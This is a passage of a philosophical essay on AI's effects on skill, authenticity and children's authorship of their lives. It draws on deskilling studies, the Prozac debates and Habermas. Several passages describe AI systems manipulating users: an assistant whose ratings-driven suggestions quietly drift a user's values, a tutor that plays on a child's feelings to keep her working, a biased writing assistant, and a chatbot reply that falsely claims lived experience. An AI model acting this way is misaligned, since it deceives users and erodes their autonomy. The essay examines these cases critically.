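Several other studies found losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant. After the assistant was removed, the people who had had it solved 71 percent of the remaining problems, against 77 percent in the control group. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared mathematics students' performance before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, students seemed to do better on word problems when unsupervised but did worse on them in supervised tests. *How AI Assistance Affects Human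 Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after it was removed, although this may be because weaker solvers asked for help more often.

Results from working life are just as mixed. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without it. In another experiment, by Autor and colleagues, a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This fits Gordon's example of the surgeon, who can do more with a good display because she already understands hearts. But in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants used AI to write a work email about a problem, then had to explain the cause without AI to an imaginary boss who hadn't read the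 email. Contractor and Reyes report that adults with less education were the ones who kept some of their gains.

So AI tutors can improve people, and the view that AI mostly lets people act cleverer than they are is too pessimistic about tutoring. That view is about right for someone who mainly wants to finish the worksheet. The difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, was how much of the work they left to the pupil.

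### What happens to experts

Experts who use AI may lose skills they already have. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can draw a box on the screen around anything suspicious. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced such software and some after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives the fall a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

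A fall of that size could cost lives, but the study can't show that AI caused it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the criticisms. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that studies like this one don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

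In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of patients before the AI was introduced, 39.5 percent while they used it and 36.3 percent after it was removed. Some of them did only a few colonoscopies in the last period, and once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the doctors, the last figure was hardly better than the first. The figures for the six experienced doctors were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. The researchers detected no lasting gain or loss of skill from using the AI.

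Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps relying on AI makes doctors less watchful, but they recover after they stop. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may have had nothing to recover from, since the AI hadn't raised their detection rate and they may never have relied on it. The trial could also easily have missed a modest change because it included so few doctors, six of whom got worse and five better.

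AI may do more for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors and used existing records.

### Is it bad to let a skill go?

The philosopher John Danaher fears that people who regularly hand their reasoning to AI assistants will lose the ability to do it themselves for lack of practice. This is often called the atrophy objection. The experiments above make it plausible for some uses, though the ones with fractions and logic puzzles covered only short tasks, not regular use.

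Erler and Müller reply with the case of Theodore, who wants to invest his savings for retirement but doesn't want to learn how. He hires an adviser, human or artificial, and spends the time he saves on things he enjoys more. His investment skills stay poor, and it would be silly to criticise him for that. Navigation is similar. Carter cites Roger McKinlay, a former president of the Royal Institute of Navigation, who reports that in simulators drivers with satellite navigation are more likely than drivers with paper maps to pass the same place twice without noticing. Plenty of drivers would accept that to avoid having to read a map.

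The reply works because Theodore is an adult giving up a skill he doesn't value, for his own purposes and at his own risk. But even he can't give up all of it. He needs to know enough about fees and risk to notice if an AI adviser has been designed to favour its maker's products, as it may have been. He could rely on a regulator or a knowledgeable friend instead, but then somebody else has to keep the skill.

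The endoscopist's position is different because her patients suffer if she misses a growth on a day when the software is down. She may find the search tedious and be glad to leave it to the software, but that has little to do with whether it is acceptable for her to lose the skill. If doctors with AI find more growths than doctors without it, her patients may still be better off overall, and her hospital can have her do some procedures unaided to stay in practice.

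Unlike many users of AI, Theodore also knows roughly what he is giving up. Contractor and Reyes asked the students who had worked without AI how much AI would have raised their scores on the second test. They guessed 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain. Those who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0, which was close. But experience doesn't always correct people. In a study by Becker and colleagues that Contractor and Reyes mention, experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 percent faster. The tools made them 19 percent slower, yet afterwards the programmers still believed they had been about 20 percent faster.

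The reply is weakest for children. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using an existing capability from forming a new one, and Theodore assumes that the person has already formed the capacities she needs to decide what is worth her time. A fourteen-year-old who lets a chatbot do her algebra can't yet know whether she'd have come to value algebra, or a career that depends on it. Erler and Müller also make an exception for moral judgement, even for adults.

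People may also lose more than the skill they meant to hand over. In the experiment with fractions, participants who had used the AI tended to skip more problems once it was gone, although that difference wasn't statistically significant overall. If the effect is real, some of them had become less willing to keep trying. Theodore may not mind being bad at investing, but he needs persistence for whatever he'd rather be doing. A patience tutor that breaks every long task into short ones carries the same risk, because the girl then gets less practice at being patient, which is what her parents wanted her to learn.

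## Does being changed by AI make a person less authentic?

Writers on enhancement use the word "authenticity" for two separate complaints, one about a person's achievements and the other about her character. Suppose that after a year of working with an AI system, a woman wins a prize for a report she could never have written before. She has also become tidier, more ambitious and less fond of her old friends. One critic might complain that the prize isn't really hers, and another that she is no longer really herself. Either complaint can be true without the other. A drug could bring a violinist success she doesn't deserve without changing her character, and a long friendship with a chatbot could change a person's character even if it brought her no success.

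### Hollow victories

Critics of enhancement fear that it replaces real achievements with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "hollow victories". A runner who takes a drug for endurance still has to run 42 kilometres, so many critics grant that the victory is hers rather than the drug's, but argue that it is worth less. Much of what people admire in a marathon time is the training it normally takes. Similarly, a mystic who reaches nirvana through psychedelic therapy has missed the years of meditation.

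The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this shows only that people value the two kinds of achievement differently, not that the unenhanced kind is better overall. Mountaineering supports the reply. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay used bottled oxygen when they climbed Everest in 1953, and Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler climbed it without any in 1978. The later ascent was a different feat and in one way a greater one, but hardly anyone calls the earlier one hollow.

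Hillary and Tenzing did climb the mountain, though, whereas people who use AI sometimes do very little. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) point out that writing coherently about a subject one knew little about used to take at least some skill, and now takes only a short prompt. They add that people put themselves into their work partly through choices they don't deliberate over, such as which words they associate or how a painter's technique blends one colour into the next. AI output tends towards an average that leaves most of this out. Less is lost when the work was already standardised, as when a university administrator sends a stock reply.

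A novelist who has a chatbot write forty openings, rejects thirty-nine and rewrites the remaining one has done something worth valuing, perhaps in the way people value a good editor's work. If she publishes the first draft it gives her, there isn't much of an achievement to value. Readers also need to know which she did, just as climbers say whether they used oxygen, because a reader who takes the novel for unaided work is admiring her for something she didn't do.

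### The accountant and his Prozac

The objection about authenticity is harder to define. The bioethicist Carl Elliott imagines an Illinois accountant who suddenly wonders whether a lawn mower and a house in the suburbs are all there is to life. Bolt (2007) explains in *True to Oneself?* that Elliott is uneasy about prescribing the antidepressant Prozac to such a man, because his gloom may be a fair response to his life and he may be better off knowing that he is in a predicament. Huang (2015) quotes Elliott's other reason in *Authenticity, Autonomy, and Enhancement*. Even a better personality would worry Elliott if it came from Prozac, "simply because it isn't my personality".

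This treats the self as something to be found, which a drug might cover up. But people who think of the self that way can just as easily favour the drug. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer's book *Listening to Prozac* describes Tess, who had been abused as a child and was depressed for years until he prescribed Prozac. *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* recounts that she stopped taking it after nine months and, about eight months later, told Kramer, "I'm not myself". Tess saw the person she was on Prozac as her true self.

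Elliott doesn't think the self is fixed, so Huang asks how he can tell a change that develops someone's self from one that replaces it. The method of change doesn't distinguish the two, because music lessons also alter children's brains, and chemists might one day make a pill with exactly the same effects on the brain as talking therapy. Elliott later moved somewhat closer to his opponents' view. In *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self* (Elliott, 2011), he writes that selves "are also made", and that patients who speak of their authentic selves are expressing a moral aspiration, not literally describing what a drug did.

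In *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000), the philosopher David DeGrazia argues that people can be true to themselves while transforming themselves, because part of being human is deciding who to become. He later argued that critics of enhancement confuse two senses of identity. A drug can change someone's narrative identity, meaning the values, traits and history she would mention if asked who she is, but not her numerical identity, which makes her the same individual she was as a child. Losing her numerical identity would be a disaster because she would no longer exist, but DeGrazia sees nothing inherently wrong with changing her narrative identity. In his view, any project of self-creation is authentic if it is autonomous and honest.

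Bolt thinks this dismisses the worry too quickly, because narrative identity is the kind people care about. Doctors implanted electrodes in the brain of a man who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 22 years, then spent a year adjusting the current. Some settings made him tireless and impulsive, others intensely happy. His friends and family no longer recognised him as the person he had been, and he lost some of those friends. Nobody doubted that he was numerically the same man, but that wouldn't have comforted them much.

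### One career change, two verdicts

The two camps can disagree as sharply about AI as they do about Prozac. Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* describes Georgia, a graduate student who can't decide whether to finish her philosophy thesis or go to law school. In Karlan's story she consults a search engine, but suppose she consults an AI career adviser instead.

Georgia has loved philosophy since she was fifteen. The adviser tells her about salaries, vacancies and the daily work of a lawyer, and she argues with it for a month. She then decides to become someone who cares more about a secure life, and applies to law school. Someone who believes that each person has a true self to discover will think she has abandoned hers, and will expect her to end up like the accountant. DeGrazia could call her decision a model of self-creation.

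The verdicts swap if the story changes slightly. In the new version, the adviser reads ten years of Georgia's messages and concludes, correctly, that she has always enjoyed winning arguments more than understanding them. She accepts this the same evening and leaves the same thesis for the same law school as before. If the self is there to be found, she is finally being true to hers, with the adviser's help. But if she has to make it herself, she is being inauthentic, because she has let the adviser make it for her.

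Leuenberger, in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, objects to Georgia's one-evening decision on the grounds that people partly choose who they are. An AI system can give someone facts about herself, but she has to decide what they mean to her. Following its advice blindly would be a moral failure even if the advice were good. Leuenberger also thinks that people who always let AI choose their music, careers or political candidates may forget how to choose for themselves. Erler and Müller's Theodore could do without skill at investing because he knew what he would rather do with his time, but people who leave such choices to AI may lose the ability to know that.

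It seems harsh to call letting an app pick your music a moral failure, and people have always relied on parents and friends for bigger decisions. Leuenberger accepts that the concern matters most for the largest decisions, and argues that a friend is easier to judge than an AI system. If a friend says that you and his cousin Alex would get on, you can ask why, and you may know whether he has been drinking or just wants to avoid spending the evening with Alex.

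Leuenberger's most original point is that AI may keep people from changing. A system that recommends whatever suits a user's profile makes the user more likely to keep behaving as the profile predicts. The user also misses bad choices that might have been good for her, such as moving to a city she dislikes, which could have pushed her to take up a new hobby. Designers could build recommenders that broaden people's tastes, but Leuenberger says that in practice they don't. Someone who thinks people discover who they are might even approve of a system that keeps Georgia as she was at fifteen. We can see what she would lose only if we think people are still creating themselves.

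Parens thinks that nearly everyone is drawn to both ideals. In a piece about Parens's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher reviews the evidence. Some deaf people refuse cochlear implants because deafness is part of who they are, while the writer Michael Chorost said that his implant had made him more human. Some poets find that antidepressants remove an obstacle to their work, and others that the drugs cut them off from part of themselves. Parens recommends moving between the two ways of seeing. Doing so won't settle what Georgia should do, but it explains why she might feel both proud of her decision and disloyal.

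Huang goes further and argues that Elliott and DeGrazia nearly agree. Elliott is sympathetic to transsexual people who seek surgery to follow an inner voice, but he criticises cosmetic eyelid surgery when people have it to satisfy the opinions of others. His worry must be social pressure rather than the size of the change, because surgery for transsexual people usually changes far more. DeGrazia shares this worry, and doubts that a woman who longs to look like a Barbie doll is choosing autonomously if she has no idea how sexist norms shaped the wish. If Huang is right, we should ask where Georgia's wish to be a lawyer came from, whether or not it matches some true self.

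### Doing without a true self

Several philosophers have tried to avoid relying on the idea of a true self. Bublitz and Merkel (2009), in *Autonomy and Authenticity of Enhanced Personality Traits*, observe that the meaning and value of authenticity remain vague, yet most current theories of autonomy rest on it. Saying that a drug has made a person's new confidence inauthentic therefore implies that she is less autonomous when she acts on it. This claim is more definite, and we can examine it without knowing what her true self was like.

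On Karlan's modest definition, a decision is authentic if it fits the ideals that a person sincerely accepts when she makes it. His clearest case is Hallie, who is hiring for a technology company and wants to be fair to all 250 applicants. She uses software to filter the résumés and hires someone who does the job well. But if the software screened people out unfairly, as such software often does, her decision was still inauthentic. Karlan accepts the awkward consequence that a manager who doesn't care about fairness can use the same filter and be authentic, so authenticity can't be all that matters.

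The definition works less well for Georgia. In one of Karlan's versions, law schools have secretly paid the search engine to favour articles that recommend law. In another, nobody has paid, and the search engine happens to show her the same articles. She wanted a representative range of views and didn't get one in either version, so both decisions seem equally inauthentic. Karlan doesn't want to say that an ordinary search is as bad as a rigged one, so he has to distinguish them by factors other than her commitments, such as how opaque the system is and how much she relies on it.

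Gordon (2022), in *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity*, asks when a belief is authentic and leaves the self out of it. She adapts four conditions that David Wasserman and Matthew Liao proposed for emotions produced by drugs. Applied to beliefs, they are:

- **Responsiveness:** the person would give up the belief if she had good reason to.
- **Proportionality:** she becomes more or less confident as the evidence changes.
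- **Non-exclusivity:** the belief doesn't take up more of her attention than its importance warrants.
- **Lack of alienation:** it doesn't make her feel estranged from her earlier self, unless that results from a change she deliberately chose.

A drug that helped someone remember facts she would have forgotten could meet all four conditions, but a drug that fixed a belief so firmly that no evidence could change it would not. Suppose Georgia's adviser has convinced her that she has a one in ten chance of a permanent academic job, and her department then tells her that four in ten of its recent graduates have one. If she still says one in ten, something is wrong with the belief, regardless of what her true self is like. Gordon's conditions are easy to apply here because beliefs should respond to evidence. A growing fondness for security doesn't have to respond to evidence in the same way, and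 many of the changes that people fear from AI are like that.

The philosopher John Christman judges whether a desire is a person's own by its history. Under the test he proposed in 1991, the desire is her own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she been paying attention. The process must not have damaged her ability to reflect, and her reflection must be reasonably clear-headed. Later he put more weight on whether she would feel alienated from the desire once she understood its history. DeGrazia's definition of autonomy similarly excludes influences that the person would consider alienating on careful reflection.

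How a person came to have a desire matters because it is easy to make them approve of it. Bolt mentions DeGrazia's example of Chiang, a man brainwashed into a mission to burn books. He may be wholeheartedly in favour of burning them, so his actions fit his present ideals. Christman's test can still count his desire as inauthentic, because brainwashing interferes with reflection and the man he used to be would have resisted it.

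The test also gives different results for Karlan's two searches. If Georgia learned that law schools had paid for what she read, she would probably feel cheated and want to reconsider, even if every article was accurate. She might not mind learning that the search engine had only predicted what she would find useful. A more suspicious student might reject both histories, and on Christman's account she would be right about her own case.

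### Drift without a culprit

Most influence from AI will probably be less dramatic than a secret payment. Schiller and colleagues describe assistants that know a user's calendar, messages and location and act for her without surprising her. Such an assistant might answer an email as she would have, or tell her when to leave for a meeting before she has looked up where it is. The paper calls this interception, because the system acts before she does. A human secretary does similar things but has her own standpoint, while the assistant has none apart from its user's.

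Schiller and colleagues also reject the idea that the self is already finished when the assistant acts on it. On their relational view, a self is a continuing process made up of its dealings with parents, friends, colleagues and tools, and preferences come out of those dealings. This makes it easy to see how an assistant could change someone without anything going wrong, but harder to say when something has gone wrong, since every self is the product of outside influence. They grant that some of these influences are worse for people than others, but we need a further standard to tell which.

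Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she is in principle able to become aware of it. Otherwise, they argue, she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments by which she understands her life. They cite signs that AI can change people without their noticing. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making the same kind of error when they no longer had its help. Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant that favoured one view, and their opinions shifted towards that view. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and 30 percent when it didn't.

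These experiments were short. Vicente and Matute tested people on only one task after removing the AI, and they measured mistakes about medical images rather than changes in values. It is reasonable to extrapolate that months of such use could gradually change what people care about, but Buijsman and colleagues themselves say they "postulate" this.

Suppose that it is true and that Georgia uses an AI assistant to plan her weeks. Its maker doesn't care whether she becomes a lawyer. But users give high ratings to tasks they can finish in an afternoon, so the assistant has learned to suggest those, and she keeps postponing the slow reading that drew her to philosophy. She starts to like finishing things and to want a career with clear results and a steady salary. Say she at first gives security 30 points out of 100 and intellectual freedom 70. If 1.5 points shift from freedom to security each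 month, she is unlikely to notice the change in any one month, but security overtakes freedom in the fourteenth. Soon afterwards she applies to law school.

Her decision is authentic by Karlan's definition because it fits what she now values. Her beliefs also meet Gordon's conditions. She is right about the salaries, she would change her mind if they fell, she doesn't brood on them, and the change has been too slow to make her feel estranged from anyone. DeGrazia's idea of self-creation gives us no reason for concern if we look only at the decision, which she made carefully, but it does if we ask whether the shift behind that decision was ever her project.

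Someone who believes in a self to be found, and who knew Georgia before the drift began, would notice it and complain. But he would also complain if she had come to care about security after having a child. Christman's test can distinguish these cases, because most parents who looked back on how a child had changed their priorities wouldn't reject the process. Suppose someone had told Georgia in the third month that her priorities were shifting because other users like short tasks. Her new desire fails the test if she would have told the assistant to stop, and passes if she would have said that she had been trying to get more done for years.

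So Christman's test can detect the drift only if someone knows the history. Georgia remembers her decision but not the year or more of suggestions behind it, and the company has records but no reason to search them for signs of drift. If she does look back, she will judge by the values the drift has given her, which is why it matters what she would have said in the third month. The awareness condition is less decisive than it first appears, because Georgia could have noticed the change if she had kept a diary, and whether that means she could "in principle" have been aware of it depends on how generously we read the phrase.

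Aboodi objects that such shifts are a problem only when they result from manipulation, and that the worry about authenticity is specific to WEIRD cultures (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) reply in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* that being alienated from one's own identity is a problem in itself. That seems right, since someone who loses her house to a landslide has lost as much as someone who loses it to an arsonist, although she has nobody to blame. Similarly, if Georgia would have rejected the drift, she has lost something she cared about, whether or not anyone intended it.

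The cultural objection has some force, since many people put duty to their family above being true to themselves. But Buijsman and colleagues point to evidence that large language models lean towards American values, so they think users from other cultures are especially at risk. A man who has no interest in authenticity may still mind if two years of AI advice have made him care less about his parents.

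Buijsman and colleagues recommend adding some friction to the choices people make with AI, so that they stop to reflect. Every September, Georgia's assistant could ask her to divide 100 points between security and freedom without its help, and then show her the previous year's answer. After twelve months, she would see that her points for security had risen from 30 to 48, two months before security overtook freedom.

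## Can people shaped by AI from childhood still be authors of their own lives?

Georgia could compare herself with the person she was before the drift began, but a girl who starts with an AI tutor at four can't. Christman's test requires an earlier self who could have objected to the change, and small children hardly have one. If someone had asked the girl in the third month whether she minded how the tutor was changing her, she would still have been four, and probably too young to judge.

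Parents have always shaped their children, and most children still grow up thinking of their lives as their own. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, the main lecture in *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas tried to explain how they can do this, and why a child whose parents had chosen her genes might not be able to.

### Two arguments against designing a child

Pugh (2015), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, finds two arguments in the lecture. The first concerns the parents' intentions. Suppose they chose genes for musical talent, and their daughter wants to be an athlete. Habermas doesn't think the genes will force her to play the violin, since she can neglect a chosen talent as easily as a natural one. But she can't undo her parents' choice or argue her way out of it, and her body reflects what someone else wanted of her. She may then feel that she shares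 the authorship of her life with her parents. If she loves music, she can make their aim her own, as children do when they follow their parents into a trade, but her parents can't know in advance whether she will.

The second argument would apply even to the girl who loves the violin. Family, language and school form everyone, so to see herself as more than the product of other people's influence, a person needs something that was there before the influence began. Habermas thinks the body she was born with can be that thing, provided no one designed it. He borrows the term "natality" from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that each birth is a new beginning and that this is why people can begin things themselves. If parents have chosen a child's genes to suit their wishes, their influence began before she was born, and nothing in her came before it. He adds that such a child could never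 be quite her parents' equal, because she can't design them in return.

Habermas would still let doctors alter an embryo's genes to prevent a terrible disease, because they can presume the consent of the person it will become. They are treating the embryo as someone who will one day be able to say yes or no, and who would almost certainly say yes. He won't presume consent to a change unless it prevents an extreme evil. Even a brilliant memory can be a curse if it leaves someone unable to forget, and high intelligence may bring envy and restless ambition.

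Habermas has to explain why parents don't need presumed consent to make a child practise scales. He answers that upbringing works through reasons, even when the child is too young to follow them. A boy can demand to know why he has to practise, he can reject the reason at fifteen, and at forty he may work out what the practice did to him and free himself from it. Habermas calls the gene, by contrast, "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".

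Habermas makes two concessions that matter for AI. The first is that when parents drill a gifted child in tennis or music before she is old enough to accept or refuse, the drilling is open to the same criticism as a genetic change if its effects are specific and irreversible. The second is that if a grown child could painlessly undo a genetic change, his objection to it would no longer apply. So the first argument depends less on biology than on whether the child can respond to or undo what someone else decided for her.

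### How good are the arguments?

Defenders of enhancement have often been rude about these arguments. Pugh quotes Buchanan, who found "profound-sounding rhetoric about freedom" without sound reasoning behind it, and Harris, who blamed a "bamboozled mind". Neither writer identifies a false premise in the remarks quoted.

Bostrom (2005) argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that a girl whose parents selected her genes has as much choice about her life as she would if chance had selected them, and probably more if they picked health, intelligence or self-control. If she feels trapped anyway, he thinks she is mistaken and that we should weigh the risk of that mistake against the risks of leaving her genes to chance. He also recalls predictions from the 1970s that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological damage when they found out. These predictions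 were wrong, which is a fair warning against predicting psychological harm without evidence. But those parents hadn't picked talents for their children, so the children had no chosen trait to resent.

Habermas himself wonders why people shouldn't get used to having designed genes and say "so what?". In *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, Wienmeister (2022) argues that he is asking how people can understand themselves as free and equal, and is making no claim about how strongly genes determine a life. She grants that his wording is ambiguous. Even so, someone would eventually have to ask gene-edited adults whether they do see themselves that way. There aren't any yet, because the scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies only in 2018.

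Against the second argument, Pugh points out that a child whose doctors removed the gene for Tay-Sachs disease also has an origin that someone arranged, yet Habermas would permit the treatment. Habermas can't justify this exception by saying that treatment imposes no values, because health is a value too, and some deaf parents don't think deafness needs curing. A pregnant woman's diet also affects her child's development, but nobody thinks a good diet takes away the child's independence. Pugh suggests that people become their own authors later, when they can examine their values and revise them. That seems right, and it greatly weakens the second argument.

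The first argument is harder to dismiss. Buchanan and his co-authors propose that parents enhance only "general-purpose means", such as a good memory, which resemble Savulescu's all-purpose goods. Habermas objects that parents can't be sure a good memory will help. Pugh replies that parents can't be sure a bedtime story won't make their child melancholy either, yet it is still reasonable to read her one. *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, a 2003 review in Times Higher Education, similarly argues that extra intelligence may have drawbacks and still be worth the risk.

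Pugh also thinks future technology might make genetic changes reversible. But he admits that a child would have to live with an unwelcome trait for years before anyone accepted her consent to reversing it, and that she might not dare to complain to parents who had spent a lot on it. So choosing widely useful traits makes a clash between parent and child unlikely, but it doesn't make the clash less painful when it happens.

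### A right to an open future

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg approached the same problem through rights, arguing that children hold some adult rights "in trust". A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs now would violate her right to walk there later. He called these rights collectively the child's right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes them as held "in escrow" and adds that the trustee protects them partly against the child herself, who might happily give them away.

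Feinberg's right to an open future doesn't require parents to be neutral. In a passage quoted in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014), he says they are "indeed expected to make every reasonable effort" to pass on their own values. They may take a child to church or fill the house with music, as long as they don't settle the important choices before she can make them.

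Every upbringing closes some options. Millum imagines Graeme, who declines to have his baby baptised into a sect that admits only people baptised as infants, so she can never join. Shamina takes a job in another city, where her son's new school offers no music lessons and one fewer foreign language. Neither parent seems to have done anything wrong, but both would have if children had a right to as many options as possible. Buchanan and his co-authors argue only for a reasonable range of options. This is more plausible, but Millum points out that Feinberg's argument gives no way of telling which options belong in the range. *No right to an open future* (Millum, 2025) concludes that no such distinct right exists, and that any justified claims made in its name follow from the child's interests or her other rights.

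An AI tutor is a good test of the idea because it could both open and narrow a child's future. Suppose a girl has had an AI tutor since she was four, and thanks to it she speaks three languages and is good at mathematics by eighteen. She could enter any profession, but she has come to like only problems that have a clear answer and someone there to praise it. She could become a historian or spend Saturday with friends, but she doesn't want to do either.

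On Millum's account, Feinberg's right doesn't cover the girl's case. Adults have no right to stop others from influencing their preferences, so there is no such right to hold in trust for a child. Some ways of influencing them are still wrong. You may put someone off whisky by explaining how heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer, but not by hypnotising him without his consent. When parents brainwash a child, they wrong her by damaging her ability to think for herself, whatever she ends up wanting. So we learn little about the tutor's effect on the girl from counting her options. We need to know how the tutor changed her tastes, and whether she can still question them.

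### Arguing with a gene and arguing with a company

At sixteen, the patient girl from the two couples' story has joined an improvised theatre group. She is always the last to speak, and she blames her patience. Her parents chose the gene in one version of the story and gave her the tutor in the other.

A child who gets an AI tutor at age four still has an undesigned origin, which is enough if authorship depends on origin. Pugh's alternative is less reassuring. If people become authors of their lives by learning to examine their values, the years in which they learn this matter more than the moment of birth, and the tutor is there for most of those years. The tutor could then affect her authorship more directly than a gene for patience would, since the gene would leave her education to other people.

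Deleting the tutor this afternoon wouldn't undo her twelve years of lessons. Nobody knows whether a habit of waiting that she learned at four is easier to lose at sixteen than an inherited one. If it isn't, what Habermas says about early drilling also applies to the tutor. But her parents could have noticed when she was seven that she was becoming hesitant and changed or stopped the lessons, a chance the gene would never have given them.

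It is also less clear whom she should blame. With the gene, she knows who made the decision and what they wanted. With the tutor, her parents wanted patience, while the company may have wanted longer sessions. Nobody wanted some of the results. If the tutor learned to use the weeping fox to keep her at her puzzles, and she has grown up afraid of disappointing people, no one chose that fear for her. The first argument is about being bound by another person's intention, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply here.

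The company could still have checked what its product was doing to children, so her fear of disappointing people isn't bad luck in the way a natural allergy is. Habermas says that once people can choose a child's genes, even leaving them alone is an omission the child can ask them to justify. The company's failure to check is the same kind of omission. Hiding the product's influence from the girl so that she never feels any conflict wouldn't help either. Habermas considered hiding a genetic design from a child and replied that this only adds deception to the original offence.

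The biggest difference is that she can talk to the tutor. It will explain a puzzle as often as she asks, which most parents won't do, and if she says the puzzles are boring, it will find others. But her mother, hearing the same complaint, might decide that she had cared too much about patience and stop trying to teach it. The tutor can't give up the aim of making her sit still for longer unless its makers have arranged for that.

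The people who can change that aim work for a company, and she has never met them. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) reports that when she advised AI companies' product teams about young users, they asked how human a system should seem, how often it should remind a teenager that it isn't a person, and when it should give an answer or only a hint. Parents make similar decisions about how close to be and how much to help, but a child can object to a parent face to face. She can respond to a product team only through the feedback button. Her parents can cancel the subscription, but that is a blunt response and doesn't help if her school requires the tutor.

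She may still be able to answer back to some extent. Children have never been able to argue with the people who write their textbooks, yet they still become independent adults. They argue with the teacher, who can skip a chapter or say that the book is wrong. An AI tutor could allow something similar if the company let parents and teachers change its aims as well as its lessons, and gave the girl more of that control as she grew up. Without this, her conversations with it resemble the exchange between parent and child that Habermas was defending only outwardly.

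He also puts great weight on people being able to look back on their upbringing. At thirty she can ask her mother why patience mattered so much to her, but by then the company may have closed or replaced the model many times. If it has kept every conversation, she could study her upbringing in more detail than anyone has before. Neugnot-Cerioli recommends that companies protect privacy by collecting and keeping as little of young people's data as possible. A company could serve both aims by giving the family the record and a plain statement of what it trained the system to do, then deleting its own copy.

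### What researchers know about children and AI

Many children already use these systems, though most start after age four. Neugnot-Cerioli's March 2026 review collects the surveys. In a large American survey by Faverio and Sidoti, about two-thirds of teenagers said they used AI chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily. Bunting and Huggins surveyed 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17 for Internet Matters and found that 64 percent had used a chatbot, most often for schoolwork and information. Thirty-five percent said that talking to one felt like talking to a friend, as did 50 percent of children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

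These surveys measure what children do and how they feel about it, but not how it affects them. Kim and colleagues came a little closer by having adolescents compare chatbots that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. The adolescents rated the friendlier chatbots as more human. Adolescents with poorer family and peer relationships and more stress and anxiety were especially drawn to them. This suggests who is most likely to become attached, though it can't show whether attachment would help or harm them.

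Neugnot-Cerioli has to rely largely on studies of adults for evidence of effects over time. Kirk and colleagues varied how personally an AI system related to its users over four weeks. With the more personal version, signs of attachment grew, and users came to see it as a companion instead of a tool. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier and saw less of other people, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. When Li and colleagues pooled studies of conversational AI for mental health, however, they found signs that it can reduce depression and distress in some settings, although the studies were short and their results varied considerably.

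Teenagers learn partly from being contradicted. When a friend takes offence or a joke falls flat, the surprise makes them revise their ideas. Neugnot-Cerioli fears that an AI companion that is always available and nearly always agrees will give them less of this practice. This is the developmental worry that bears most directly on authorship. If she is right, teenagers may get worse at answering back to anyone, not just the AI, because they have had so little to argue against. Her concern is a reasonable inference from research on how adolescents learn from one another, but no one has yet shown it happening with AI.

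Small changes in an AI's wording may matter here. At a two-day workshop that Neugnot-Cerioli's team organised, company staff and child experts wrote two AI replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous when she talks to others. Both gave the same practical advice, but one added, "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age". This is false, and could lead the teenager to trust the advice because of an experience that never happened. The workshop was a thought experiment, so it didn't measure how much a sentence like this would sway a real fourteen-year-old.

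Most of the research consists of surveys and short studies, and Neugnot-Cerioli notes that a chatbot can change substantially while researchers are still collecting data. Her review covers only ages 13 to 18. The experiments with school mathematics are better designed, but they measure what pupils learned rather than how they developed as people. Long-term evidence about early childhood can't exist yet. A child who was four when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is now about eight, so it will be a decade before anyone can ask such children, as adults, whether their lives feel like their own.

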